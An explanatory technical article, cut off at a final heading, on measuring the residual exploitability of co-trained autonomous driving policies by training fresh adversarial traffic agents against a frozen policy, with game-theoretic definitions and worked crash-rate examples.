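# Residual exploitability of co-trained driving policies against freshly trained adversaries

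## Why the training adversary cannot judge the finished policy

Residual exploitability measures how much avoidable harm hostile traffic can still cause to an automated driving system after its developers have trained it against such traffic. It applies to systems that learn to drive in simulation alongside an opponent, a second learned program that controls another road user and is rewarded when the driving system fails. Such a system often finishes training with few crashes against that opponent, but a different opponent may cause many more. To estimate residual exploitability, testers freeze the finished system, train new opponents against it and record the harm they cause.

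### Driving policies, episodes and adversaries

A driving policy is the learned function that turns what a vehicle observes into steering, braking and acceleration, or into a planned path. The observations can be camera images or a few numbers. One network discussed below takes only the vehicle's speed, its speed relative to the car ahead and the time gap between the two. Training happens mostly in a simulator, in episodes. In each episode, the simulator places vehicles on a road and the policy chooses an action many times a second until a time limit or a collision.

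Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. After each action the simulator returns a numerical reward, and the learning algorithm makes actions that led to high total reward more likely. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal as a policy that maximises the expected reward accumulated over time. For a car, designers typically reward progress along the route and heavily penalise collisions and leaving the road.

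An adversary is also a policy, but it controls a different road user, such as the car in front or a pedestrian, and has an opposing reward. It has no access to the driving policy's sensors. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that other drivers can affect a car's camera image only by acting in the physical world. They cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear.

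### One round of co-training

In co-training, the driving policy and an adversary train against each other, either simultaneously or in alternation. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) sets out the alternating procedure for simulated walking and swimming robots, using an adversary that pushed on their bodies.

The developers start with a policy that can handle ordinary driving and hold its parameters constant. The adversary controls the lead car for thousands of episodes and earns reward for small gaps and collisions. Its speed changes are nearly random at first and have little effect. Eventually some sequence of accelerating and braking causes a crash, and the algorithm makes that sequence more frequent. The developers then hold the adversary constant and train the driving policy against it, with a penalty for every crash, until the policy avoids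 most crashes. In the next round, the adversary resumes training against the updated policy, on which its old maneuvers no longer work. The rounds continue until neither side improves or the computing budget runs out.

Pinto and colleagues kept the adversary learning because the policy could overfit to the particular actions of a fixed one. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) applies the same alternating training to driving, in scenes built from recorded traffic. Its adversary's objective is the negative of the driving policy's reward, so the adversary is rewarded even for making the car stall at a junction. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) states the hope behind such schemes, that training the two together forces the policy to learn skills that generalise instead of overfitting to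 a static set of scenarios.

A claim that a driving policy is robust covers opponents outside the training process, but a crash count against the training adversary includes no such opponents. Some evaluations still rely on that count. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains an adversary against an initial policy, trains a "robust" policy among the resulting adversaries, and then measures the improvement among those same adversaries.

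### What a low crash count can mean

*Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2020) describes two tricks that adversarial lead cars, trained in separate runs, found against the same car-following network on a highway. In one run, the lead car kept speeding up and slowing down until the follower was accelerating hard towards it, then braked as hard as it could. In another, it slowed until both cars were at low speed, accelerated back to its maximum speed, waited for the follower to rush after it, and braked. Both tricks exploited the network's tendency to keep accelerating whenever the time gap exceeded its two-second target, even if the lead car was already slowing down.

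Suppose that developers co-train this follower with an adversary that has found the first trick, and that after enough rounds crashes nearly stop. This co-training is hypothetical, though the two tricks are real. At least three explanations would fit the low crash count. The follower may have learned to compare speeds before closing a gap, which removes the flaw and defeats the second trick too. Or it may have learned that a lead car whose speed swings up and down is about to brake, and so hangs back only when it sees that pattern. It would then still run into a lead car that slows once and speeds up once. Or the follower may have barely changed. Perhaps it brakes a fraction earlier, which spoils the adversary's timing, and the adversary never finds the new timing. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021) warn in *ARC* that an adversary can get stuck on one strategy or adapt too slowly to an improving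 policy.

A policy can also avoid crashes by driving too cautiously to be useful. According to *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), unconstrained adversarial training can deprive the policy of any useful learning signal, and the policy then becomes overly conservative instead of learning to avoid accidents. For example, a car that stays hundreds of metres behind the vehicle it is following is hard to hit, and only a separate test in ordinary driving would show that it is too cautious.

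A policy can learn to beat one opponent and remain vulnerable to the next, so its score against a familiar opponent can be completely misleading. The clearest documented case comes from simulated robots. Gleave and colleagues studied a game in which one humanoid robot tries to run past another. They trained a blocker that won 87 per cent of games, then trained the runner further against that blocker, whose win rate fell to around 10 per cent. They then trained a new blocker against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first one originally had, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner up. This was a single episode of retraining, not a long co-training run, and the percentages can't be applied to cars.

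*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* provides milder evidence from driving. Policies trained against a "heuristic" attack crashed in 27.9 per cent of test episodes under that attack and in 33.1 per cent under the paper's own learned attack (averages over six learning algorithms). The paper interprets such increases as a failure to generalise to unseen attacks. However, policies trained only on replayed traffic recordings, which had met neither attack, went from 31.0 to 37.4 per cent between the same two tests. Much of the rise may therefore reflect a harder attack rather than overfitting. In either case, an evaluator who tested a policy only against its training attack would have underestimated how often it crashed under the learned one.

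### The test in four steps

The remedy is to bring in attackers that the policy has never had a chance to learn from.

1. Freeze the policy. Co-training ends, and from this point no attack changes the policy's parameters.
2. Fix what an attacker may do. The testers write down the permitted attacker set, meaning all the behaviour they will allow: how the attacking vehicles may move, what they may observe, how many there are and how realistic they must be.
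3. Train fresh adversaries. These are adversaries that start learning after co-training has ended, against the frozen policy. One is not enough, because Kuutti and colleagues found in 2020 that a single training run tends to converge on one type of behaviour, and that the behaviour differs a good deal between runs.
4. Measure the harm. Each finished adversary drives against the frozen policy in new episodes, and the testers count crashes or whatever other harm they have chosen. The strongest adversary supplies the result.

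The ideal attacker is the best response, the permitted adversary that does the most harm to the particular frozen policy being tested. Training finds only an approximation to it, so Gleave and colleagues describe their attack as a lower bound on exploitability. If a fresh adversary causes a crash in three episodes out of ten, the worst case is at least about that bad, allowing for sampling error. If it causes no crashes, the policy may be robust or the attack may have been weak.

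In the highway example, a follower that compares speeds should withstand the test's fresh adversaries. One that memorised a pattern should fail against the second trick, and one whose training adversary stalled should fail against the first trick with better timing. The harm figure alone cannot distinguish these two failures, so testers also have to look at how the adversary beat the follower.

Some of the measured harm is not due to flaws in the policy. Gleave and colleagues limited their experiments to strictly competitive games partly because even the optimal policy may be exploitable in a cooperative activity such as driving. A driver relies on others to behave tolerably, and some permitted attacks may succeed against any driver. Residual exploitability is the worst-case harm minus the part that no driving policy could have avoided.

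### Why the policy has to stand still

To the adversary, the driving policy is part of the environment. When the adversary brakes, the learning algorithm uses the outcome to adjust the odds of braking that way again. During co-training this feedback becomes outdated because the driving policy keeps changing, so a manoeuvre that caused a crash early in training may cause none later. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the same action in the same situation always has the same distribution of consequences, and this assumption fails for both players when they learn at the same time.

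Freezing the driving policy makes the adversary's environment stable again. The policy may still act with some randomness, but the probability of each action in a given situation no longer changes, so the policy becomes a fixed property of the environment, like the friction of the road. Formally, as Gleave and colleagues point out, holding the victim's policy fixed reduces a two-player game to a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single decision-maker in an environment with stable rules. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) likewise describes the game with a fixed victim as a standard reinforcement learning task.

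Testers can therefore use an off-the-shelf algorithm, and the attacker does not need to know the network's internals. In Gleave and colleagues' set-up, the adversary could interact with the victim without limit but had no access to its weights. The best response is also fixed, so two laboratories that attack the same frozen policy under the same rules are searching for the same thing, and the stronger result replaces the weaker one.

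Some driving policies carry memory from moment to moment within an episode, even after their parameters are frozen. This memory is a hidden part of the attacker's environment, which makes learning harder, but the attacker is still the only learner.

Freezing the policy is also realistic. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. A vehicle that kept learning on the road would need a different test.

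### Where the trained attacker comes from

Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed a trained adversary as a benchmark for collision avoidance. They argued that random or scripted obstacles tend to miss the dangerous situations specific to the system under test, whereas a learning attacker adapts to that system. The attacker could aim to ram the car, make it hit something else, or push it off its intended path. Their case study tested only ramming, on an urban track with three additional cars in the racing simulator TORCS.

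Behzadan and Munir compared two drivers. One used model-predictive control, which chooses actions by simulating their consequences a short way ahead, and the other was a network trained by reinforcement learning. Averaged over 100 runs, the adversary needed 470 episodes to converge on a strategy against the first driver and 890 against the second. Its attacks took 22.44 seconds to produce a collision with the first and 51.31 seconds with the second. They concluded that the learned driver was more resilient to direct collisions. However, the adversary also collected a higher total reward against the learned driver (15,400 against 13,900), which they read as a sign of weaker robustness. Their journal version adds damage figures that barely differ, at 46.4 per cent for the learned driver and 44.7 per cent for the other. They reported no crash probability, so their results don't show how often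 each driver fails.

Kuutti and colleagues objected in 2020 that the adversary in that study could behave unlike any human driver. In the study's examples, the adversary came up on the target from behind at high speed, which made a collision very hard to avoid and would have put the adversary at fault. They limited the speed and acceleration of their own adversary and placed it in front of the target. They tested it against two car-following networks that both had to keep a two-second gap. One had learned by imitating an expert driver, and the other had learned by reinforcement and came from Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues (2019), *End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Longitudinal Control Using Advantage Actor Critic*. Both had already driven for ten simulated hours behind lead cars that performed scripted manoeuvres, including emergency ones.

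| Result | Imitation network | Reinforcement-learning network |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions in ten hours of scripted tests | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest distance to the lead car in those tests | 23.8 m | 7.8 m |
| Collisions in 50,000 episodes with adversaries in training | 11,227 | 16 |

The imitation network looked safer than the other network on the scripted tests, but under attack it crashed in about 22 per cent of episodes, while the other almost never crashed. The reversal is too large to blame on noise. However, the crash counts cover the adversaries' entire training, including their clumsy early attempts, so they understate what a finished adversary could do. The other network's 16 collisions also came late. In one of the four speed ranges tested, the first occurred on average at episode 2,451 of 2,500, and a longer attack might well have found more.

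Neither study tested a co-trained policy. Behzadan and Munir mention training the adversary and the collision-avoidance system together only in their closing remarks, as a possible defence for others to investigate. Kuutti and colleagues attacked already published networks, and state that they aimed to find failures, not to train a model to withstand them. Because neither experiment included a training adversary, there was no earlier score to compare with the new attackers' results.

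## Defining and calculating residual exploitability

### Harm, worst case and game value

To compare attack results across policies and adversaries, testers need a single measure of harm. Let H(π, ν) be the expected harm when driving policy π shares the road with adversary ν. The examples here use the probability of a crash in an episode, so H = 0.3 means three crashes in ten episodes on average. Testers could instead use impact speed, or a weighted total that also counts leaving the road and blocking a junction. They must choose the measure before the attack begins and use it for every policy they compare.

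The worst-case harm of a policy is the harm that the most damaging permitted adversary causes:

W(π) = max H(π, ν), over every ν in the permitted attacker set

The adversary that reaches this maximum is the best response to π. The game value is the lowest worst-case harm that any driving policy can achieve:

h* = min W(π), over every driving policy π

Residual exploitability is the difference:

residual exploitability of π = W(π) − h*

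A policy's residual exploitability is its worst-case harm minus h*, the lowest worst-case harm any policy can achieve. It cannot be negative, and it is zero when no other policy has a lower worst case. Subtracting h* excludes unavoidable harm, such as crashes with a car that the rules allow to cut in one metre ahead and brake hard.

Co-training aims to find a policy that achieves h*. Both *From Attacks to Curricula* and *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* use this nested form as their training objective, with expected return in place of harm, so the driving policy maximises the lowest return that an adversary can force on it.

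The overfitting gap compares two adversaries and leaves the policy the same:

overfitting gap of π = H(π, strongest fresh adversary) − H(π, training adversary)

Testers can always calculate the overfitting gap, because it does not involve the game value. However, a bad policy can have no gap. For example, a policy that crashes in 30 per cent of episodes against every adversary has no overfitting gap, but its residual exploitability is 22 percentage points if the game value is 8 per cent.

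### Three policies and two attacks

Suppose the permitted attacker set contains only two adversaries, one that brakes hard in front of the car and one that cuts in. Developers trained policy A against the braking adversary and policy B against the one that cuts in. Policy C handles both attacks moderately well. The numbers, including the game value of 8 per cent, are invented.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
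| Crash probability under hard braking | 2% | 35% | 8% |
| Crash probability under cutting in | 40% | 3% | 8% |
| Worst-case harm | 40% | 35% | 8% |
| Residual exploitability | 32 points | 27 points | 0 |
| Average on a suite that is 90% braking | 5.8% | 31.8% | 8% |

Policy C has the lowest worst-case crash rate, although it is only second-best under each attack. Policy A is best on the two figures that are easiest to obtain. It crashes in only 2 per cent of episodes against its own training adversary, and on a fixed scenario suite with nine braking scenes for every cut-in, it averages 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 40 = 5.8 per cent, against 8 per cent for C. But an attacker who can choose between braking and cutting in will cut in every time, and A then crashes in 40 per cent of episodes. A would crash less often than C if real traffic had the suite's mix of events and nobody was trying to cause a crash.

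The game value can also depend on whether a driving policy may randomise. Without C, the better single policy would be B, with a worst case of 35 per cent. A car that chose between A and B at random before each trip, with equal probability, would crash in 18.5 per cent of episodes under braking and 21.5 per cent under cutting in. Its worst case would therefore be 21.5 per cent, provided that the adversary could not tell which policy was driving. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, point out that such a minimax problem may not have an equilibrium in single, fixed policies, and that its most general form searches over probability distributions of policies. Testers who quote a game value should therefore state whether it allows such mixtures. The adversary gains nothing by mixing attacks against a frozen policy, because a mixture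 cannot cause more crashes on average than the most harmful attack in it.

### Exploitability and NashConv

The term exploitability comes from game theory. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it for two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Let v_i be the expected payoff of player i, v_i* that player's game value, and b(π_i) the best response to policy π_i. Each player's shortfall is

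δ_i(π_i) = v_i* − v_i(π_i, b(π_i))

NashConv is the sum of the two players' shortfalls, and exploitability is NashConv divided by the number of players. Both are zero at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only its own policy.

In the driving case, the driving policy's payoff is −H. Its game value is then −h*, its payoff against the best response is −W(π), and its shortfall is W(π) − h*. Residual exploitability is therefore the driving policy's δ_i, without the adversary's term in the sum.

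The adversary's shortfall is h* minus the lowest harm that any driving policy could achieve against that adversary. When the two shortfalls are added, h* cancels:

NashConv(π, ν) = W(π) − min H(π′, ν), over every driving policy π′

This avoids having to know the game value, but it mixes the adversary's weaknesses into the score. Suppose that no driving policy can get below 2 per cent against the braking adversary. Policy C paired with that adversary then has a NashConv of 8 − 2 = 6 points and an exploitability of 3, although C has no avoidable weakness. All 6 points arise because the adversary is too easy to beat. Both players' strategies may be worth scoring in poker, but developers put only the driving policy on the road, so only its shortfall matters here. Leaving the adversary out of the score means that h* no longer cancels.

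The overfitting gap cannot exceed the NashConv of the co-trained pair, because the policy's harm under its training adversary is at least the minimum in the NashConv formula. For A and the braking adversary, both are 38 points.

### Why a trained attacker gives a lower bound

W(π) is the maximum over all permitted adversaries, so no single one of them can cause more harm than W(π). If ν̂ is an adversary that the testers have trained, then

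H(π, ν̂) ≤ W(π)

The inequality holds however the testers found the adversary, even if its training never converged. If they train several adversaries, the most harmful one gives the tightest bound. The inequality may not hold if the adversary falls outside the permitted attacker set, for example by braking harder than the set allows. The measured value of H also has sampling error.

A trained adversary can fall short of W(π) because its design rules out the best response. In *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Abe and Kaneko (2021) search for best responses within predefined classes of policies. If the true best response lies outside those classes, they can estimate only a restricted exploitability. Similarly, the rules of a driving test may permit a lead car to slow down, speed up and then brake, but an adversary network without memory may be unable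 to carry out that sequence.

The search can also miss attacks that the design allows. The adversary in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* generates several candidate trajectories and estimates how badly the driving policy would do against each. To save time, it compares the candidates with stored recent drives instead of simulating each encounter. In a check with 12,800 full simulations, the driving policy's average return was 29.9 against attacks chosen by this shortcut and 27.6 against attacks chosen by full simulation, so the shortcut missed some stronger attacks.

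In the three-policy example, testers who trained only braking adversaries against policy A would measure 2 per cent. No policy's worst case can be below the game value, which is 8 per cent here, so anyone who knew that value would see that the attack was incomplete.

### When the game value is unknown

Testers rarely know h* because, as Timbers and colleagues note, computing the game value is in general as hard as computing an optimal policy. A developer who could calculate h* could usually have built the best possible driver instead. Theory is also of little help with trained networks. For example, *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* proves that an idealised version of its training converges to an equilibrium, but the proof assumes that both sides optimise exactly at every step.

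In simple settings, testers can try to choose the rules so that h* is zero. In *ARC*, Kuutti and colleagues kept the lead car between 12 and 30 metres per second and limited its braking to 6 metres per second squared, aiming to make every collision preventable. If they succeeded, their raw collision counts need no correction. Five fresh adversaries failed to cause any collisions with one of their policies, which supports the assumption. But in ordinary driving that policy stayed an average of 585 metres behind the lead car, and a crash count rewards such excessive caution. Testers therefore have to count lost progress as harm, or take the minimum only over policies that meet a stated standard of useful driving.

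Outside such settings, testers can sometimes bound h* from above and below. The worst-case harm of any known policy is an upper limit on h*. The lowest harm that any driver can achieve against one chosen adversary is a lower limit. Both limits require an exact best response, but training gives only approximate ones. If testers estimate h* as the lowest attack result among several policies, the estimate may be too high because none of the policies is optimal, or too low because the attack that produced it was weak.

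Many studies can therefore report only raw harm, which amounts to setting h* to zero. In the example, that gives 40, 35 and 8 per cent instead of 32, 27 and 0 points. More generally, suppose that the estimate of h* is too high by e and that the strongest attack falls short of W(π) by a. Then, leaving sampling error aside,

reported value = true residual exploitability − a − e

If the estimate of h* were 12 per cent instead of 8, A would score 28 points, B 23 and C −4. The negative score would show a problem with either the estimate or the strength of the attack.

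The error e is the same for every policy tested under the same rules with the same harm measure, so it doesn't change their ranking or the differences between them in points. It does change percentage improvements. For example, replacing A with C cuts raw harm by 80 per cent but residual exploitability by 100 per cent. The attack shortfall a is a bigger problem because it can differ between policies. If the attack works poorly on one policy, that policy can move up the ranking without being any safer.

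### Five levels of test

Each test below gives a lower bound on W(π). The tests differ mainly in how much the attacker can adapt to the frozen policy and how closely it resembles the training adversary.

1. The same adversary. Testers run the frozen policy against its training adversary again. Many crashes mean that co-training left a known weakness in place. Few crashes show only that the policy copes with this opponent, as A does with braking. The result also supplies the second term of the overfitting gap.

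2. Stored adversaries from other training runs. This test is cheap and can expose a policy that has memorised one opponent. Vinitsky and colleagues swapped adversaries between training runs of simulated robots that differed only in their random seeds. Robots that had trained against one adversary earned high rewards against it and far lower rewards against adversaries from other runs, so the researchers called the original scores deceptive. Robots that had trained against three adversaries held up much better, though the researchers conceded that those adversaries might simply have been weaker. Stored attacks can also work on unfamiliar targets. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), one fixed adversary remained effective against driving planners on which it had not trained. Yet a stored adversary has never learned from the policy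 under test, so its failure is weak evidence of safety. If every training run had produced a braking adversary, all of them would miss A's weakness to cutting in.

3. The same scenario generator, rerun against the frozen policy. A scenario generator proposes movements for other vehicles and selects those that look most harmful to a given policy. Rerunning it produces scenes that suit the finished policy instead of an earlier version. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) applied one generator to three driving policies and found different failures. Side impacts were the main weakness of a rule-based lane follower, at 42.86 per cent, whereas a simple car-following model failed about equally often through front, side and rear impacts. But a generator that only selects cannot use an attack that it never proposes. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*,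 also training the generator to propose more harmful movements lowered the driving policies' average reward from 41.03 to 39.01. For policies that had already trained against such a generator, the drop was from 44.60 to 43.47.

4. A fresh adversary of the same kind. Testers train a new adversary against the frozen policy, with the same learning method, controls and reward as the training adversary. It can find a new version of an old trick, and it can expose a policy whose training adversary stopped improving too early. Kuutti and colleagues did this in *ARC* with five new lead cars. The match was not quite exact, since the adversaries in co-training could also observe the follower's pedal command and the fresh ones could not. An adversary of the same kind also has the same blind spots. A lead car that can only accelerate and brake will never cut in, so A would pass this test too.

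5. A fresh adversary of a different kind. Here the testers change the learning method, the reward, the starting position or the available manoeuvres, while staying within the permitted attacker set. In the example, this is the test designed to find A's 40 per cent. A partial version appears in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, which tested its policies under other generators without training a fresh adversary for each policy. Policies from its full training method crashed in 28.9 per cent of episodes under its own generator and in 27.1, 26.3 and 21.7 per cent under three others. That is no sign of overfitting, but the other generators may have been weaker attackers. A rise in crashes would be ambiguous too, as it was for the policies trained against the heuristic attack, unless testers also ran both adversaries on a policy that had trained against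 neither.

A tester who runs several of these should take the highest harm figure as the estimate of W(π), whichever level it came from.

### When the two sides' rewards are not opposites

In many co-training schemes the adversary's reward is not the exact negative of the driving policy's. The definitions of W(π) and h* still work, because they depend only on H, and testers can attack the frozen policy in the same way whatever reward it learned from. The NashConv shortcut does not work, because the game value cancels only when one side's value is the negative of the other's. With separate rewards, a game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, which leaves no single value to subtract. A policy may also show residual exploitability by design, for instance if its developers accepted a slightly higher crash risk in exchange for faster travel.

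The choice of reward also affects how close an adversary can get to the worst case. In *ARC*, the adversary's reward at each step is one divided by the time gap in seconds, capped at 100. Kuutti and colleagues note that an episode with a collision can bring a lower total reward because it ends early. They discount future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so holding a half-second gap indefinitely is worth 2 / (1 − 0.99) = 200, while the final step of a crash is worth at most 100. This comparison is rough because the steps just before a crash also bring high rewards, but the adversary could sometimes get a higher total by keeping the gap short than by causing a crash. Its crash count would still be a lower bound on W(π), but might stay below W(π) even with perfect training.

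Researchers disagree about which reward an adversary should have. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* argues for the negative of the driving policy's reward, because an attacker rewarded only for collisions will miss other failures, such as leaving the road. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), in which the adversary tampers with the car's inputs, argues that a negated reward can lead the attacker to reduce comfort or efficiency instead of causing serious danger. For a test of a frozen policy, the simplest solution is to reward the fresh adversary with H, so that if H counts only crashes, the adversary gets no reward for delaying the car.

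*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* makes staying on the road map a hard condition but subtracts a penalty for unrealistic movement from the adversary's score. A hard condition belongs in the definition of the permitted attacker set and leaves H unchanged, while a penalty makes the adversary give up some harm to move more realistically.

The size of this effect depends on how heavily the penalty counts. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, the ideal adversary under such a penalty chooses each trajectory with a probability proportional to

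(its probability in ordinary traffic) × exp(−return of the driving policy / τ)

where a larger τ keeps the adversary closer to ordinary traffic. To apply this to policy A, replace the negative return with crash probability and suppose that ordinary traffic contains nine braking events for every cut-in. With τ = 0.1, the adversary cuts in about 83 per cent of the time and causes a crash in 33.6 per cent of episodes. With τ = 1, it cuts in only 14 per cent of the time and the figure falls to 7.3 per cent. As τ approaches zero the result approaches the worst case of 40 per cent, and as τ grows it approaches the suite average of 5.8 per cent. A harm figure from such an adversary is hard to interpret unless the testers also report τ.

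## Deciding what the fresh adversary may do

A vehicle with no restrictions can hit almost any car. It can come up from behind at twice the car's speed, or swerve across the centre line just before the two meet, and no driving policy can avoid it. If testers permit such attacks, the worst-case harm of every policy is close to 100 per cent, and so is the game value. Every policy then looks terrible by raw harm but nearly perfect by residual exploitability, which is worst-case harm minus the game value. Testers can't use either measure to distinguish good policies from bad ones until they fix a permitted set of attackers.

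Loosening a limit only adds adversaries to the set, so neither W(π) nor the game value h* can fall. Residual exploitability can rise or fall, depending on whether the added attacks expose flaws in the policy or would defeat any driver.

### Speed and acceleration

In their 2020 experiments, Kuutti and colleagues always kept the lead car's acceleration between −6 and 2 m/s² but tried four speed ranges. For each range, they trained five adversaries against each car-following network for 2,500 episodes apiece. The table gives the average number of collisions per training run.

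| Permitted speed of the lead car | Imitation network | Reinforcement-learning network |
|---|---|---|
| 17–30 m/s | 486.6 | 0 |
| 12–30 m/s | 799.6 | 0 |
| 17–35 m/s | 315.2 | 1.2 |
| 12–35 m/s | 644.0 | 2.0 |

The imitation network had more collisions when the lead car was allowed to drive more slowly, as expected, but fewer when it was allowed to drive faster. Widening the speed range from 12–30 m/s to 12–35 m/s cannot lower the worst case, because every attack possible in the narrower range is still possible. The adversaries probably needed longer to find the crashes in the larger space, since the first collision came at episode 579 on average, compared with episode 245 in the narrower range. Testers who loosen a limit should therefore also run the adversaries they trained under the tighter limit, and keep the higher result.

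The reinforcement-learning network crashed only when the lead car could reach 35 m/s (126 km/h), an ordinary speed on many European motorways. For their later work on co-training, Kuutti and colleagues chose 12–30 m/s because that range had produced the most collisions, but this was true only of the imitation network. The reinforcement-learning network would have had no collisions in that range.

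### When a crash counts as the policy's mistake

In *ARC*, Kuutti and colleagues limit the adversarial lead car to speeds of 12–30 m/s and accelerations of −6 to 2 m/s², partly so that every crash would be the follower's mistake. Whether the limits achieve this depends on the gap between the cars.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s when the leader brakes at 6 m/s² to 12 m/s, the lowest speed it may drive. The follower reacts after 0.5 seconds and brakes at 3.9 m/s², roughly the limit for tyres at a friction coefficient of 0.4, the lowest in the experiments. The leader takes 3 seconds and 63 metres to slow down, then continues at 12 m/s. The follower covers 15 metres before it starts to brake and another 97 while braking, reaching 12 m/s after 5.1 seconds, when the leader has covered 88 metres. The follower has closed the gap by about 23.5 metres, so it needed at least that much at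 the start to avoid a collision.

For a follower that brakes no harder than the leader, the general formula is

gap needed = (v − u) r + ½ (v − u)² (1/b − 1/a)

where v is the initial speed of both cars, u the leader's final speed, r the reaction time, a the leader's braking and b the follower's.

At 30 m/s, a two-second gap is 60 metres, which is ample. A half-second gap is only 15 metres, and the follower hits the leader at a closing speed of about 8 m/s even if it brakes immediately after those 0.5 seconds. Some crashes within the limits are therefore unavoidable once the leader brakes. The follower could still have prevented them by dropping back earlier, provided the episode didn't begin with the cars too close together. In that sense the claim in *ARC* holds.

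Speed and acceleration limits no longer protect the following car once the attacker may change lanes, because the attacker can create a short gap by pulling in 15 metres ahead and then brake. Testers who permit cut-ins need a further rule, such as a minimum distance when the attacker enters the lane or a delay before it may brake hard.

The calculation also assumes that the leader can brake at 6 m/s² on a road where the follower can manage only 3.9 m/s². If the same friction applied to both cars, the follower would need 9 metres, and the half-second gap would be enough. A test on slippery roads should either apply the friction to the attacker too or state that it does not.

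### Judging avoidability crash by crash

On roads with several lanes and junctions there is no such simple formula, so testers often classify crashes after they have happened. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, used language models to write collision scenarios for the CARLA driving simulator and then checked the last two seconds before each impact. They counted a collision as avoidable if, at any moment they sampled, the tested car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side, or a clear distance ahead greater than

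v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres

which is the distance it needs to stop from speed v when braking at 6.5 m/s², plus a margin. About 60 per cent of the collisions passed. That is an average over two settings of the tested car's speed policy, with 39.8 per cent in one and 80.3 per cent in the other. Ghazal and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves and describe the label as only weak evidence of a weakness that developers could correct.

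The rule can err in both directions. Suppose a follower keeps a two-second gap at 30 m/s and then ignores the leader's braking. Two seconds before impact it is 36 metres behind, but the rule requires 71. Unless there is room at the side, the crash counts as unavoidable, although the follower could have prevented it by braking within the first 2.5 seconds, even on the slippery road. Conversely, a car travelling at 15 m/s on that road with an obstacle 22 metres ahead needs 29 metres to stop, but the rule requires only 19, so the crash counts as avoidable. The side-space condition has a similar fault because it ignores whether the car could reach the space in time.

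Testers can also replay the crash with a planner in place of the driving policy. Given the attacker's recorded path, the planner searches for any path that the tested car could physically have driven without being hit. If an exhaustive search finds none, the crash was unavoidable from the point where the replay began. Finding one is much weaker evidence that the crash was avoidable, because the planner has the attacker's whole path in advance. It can move the car onto the hard shoulder two seconds before an oncoming car swerves across the centre line, when a real driver would have had no reason to. The recorded attacker also cannot react, whereas a live one might have followed the car onto the shoulder. Replay therefore tends to label too many crashes avoidable. Testers can reduce this error by starting the replay only when the attacker's behaviour first becomes visibly abnormal.

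Two methods instead build the check into the attacker, using the largest feasible region, meaning the situations from which the tested car could still avoid a collision. *FREA* (2024) guides the attacking vehicles with this region and reports far fewer unavoidable collisions. *SaFeR* (2026) approximates the region by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored data without new trials, and uses it as a boundary on the attack. A learned boundary is probably least accurate close to a crash, where examples are scarce and the attacker mostly operates. If the estimated region is too small, the attacker must avoid some situations that a competent driver would survive, and the test misses flaws. If it is too large, the score includes situations in which the tested car could not avoid a collision.

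### Numbers, information and traffic rules

A single attacker usually leaves the tested car an escape route, but two attackers can block it. In an example from Ghazal and colleagues, one car cuts in from the front left while another moves up on the right to block the tested car. Permitting several attackers can reveal that a policy swerves without checking the next lane, a flaw that a lone attacker might never trigger. It also raises the game value, since enough cooperating vehicles can box in any car. One compromise is to permit one hostile vehicle and let the rest of the traffic drive normally.

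An attacker that observes more can do at least as much harm, because it can ignore whatever it doesn't need. The lead car in the 2020 experiments observed the follower's speed and acceleration, the relative speed and the time gap, all of which a well-equipped car could estimate. An attacker that also reads the policy's pedal command, as the training adversaries in *ARC* did, can brake at the instant the policy commands acceleration. Giving the attacker such signals is defensible for a cautious upper estimate of what hostile traffic could do, but testers should remove them when estimating what a malicious human could do.

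Traffic rules raise the question of who is to blame for a collision. Adaptive Stress Testing, an earlier method, searches for likely collisions by steering simulated pedestrians. Kuutti and colleagues criticised it because the pedestrian was to blame in most of the collisions it found. In *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) assign blame with a right-of-way rule from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of careful driving. If the attacker enters a junction first and the tested car fails to yield, they record a decision failure.

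However, a crash can be avoidable even when the other driver is to blame. An attentive car can stop for a driver who creeps through a red light, for example. Real drivers run red lights, but an attacker that must obey every rule will never test whether the car stops for them. If the attacker may break any rule, the score will include many crashes for which nobody would blame the tested car. Residual exploitability counts avoidable harm whoever is to blame, so legality alone should not determine what the attacker may do.

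### Closeness to human driving

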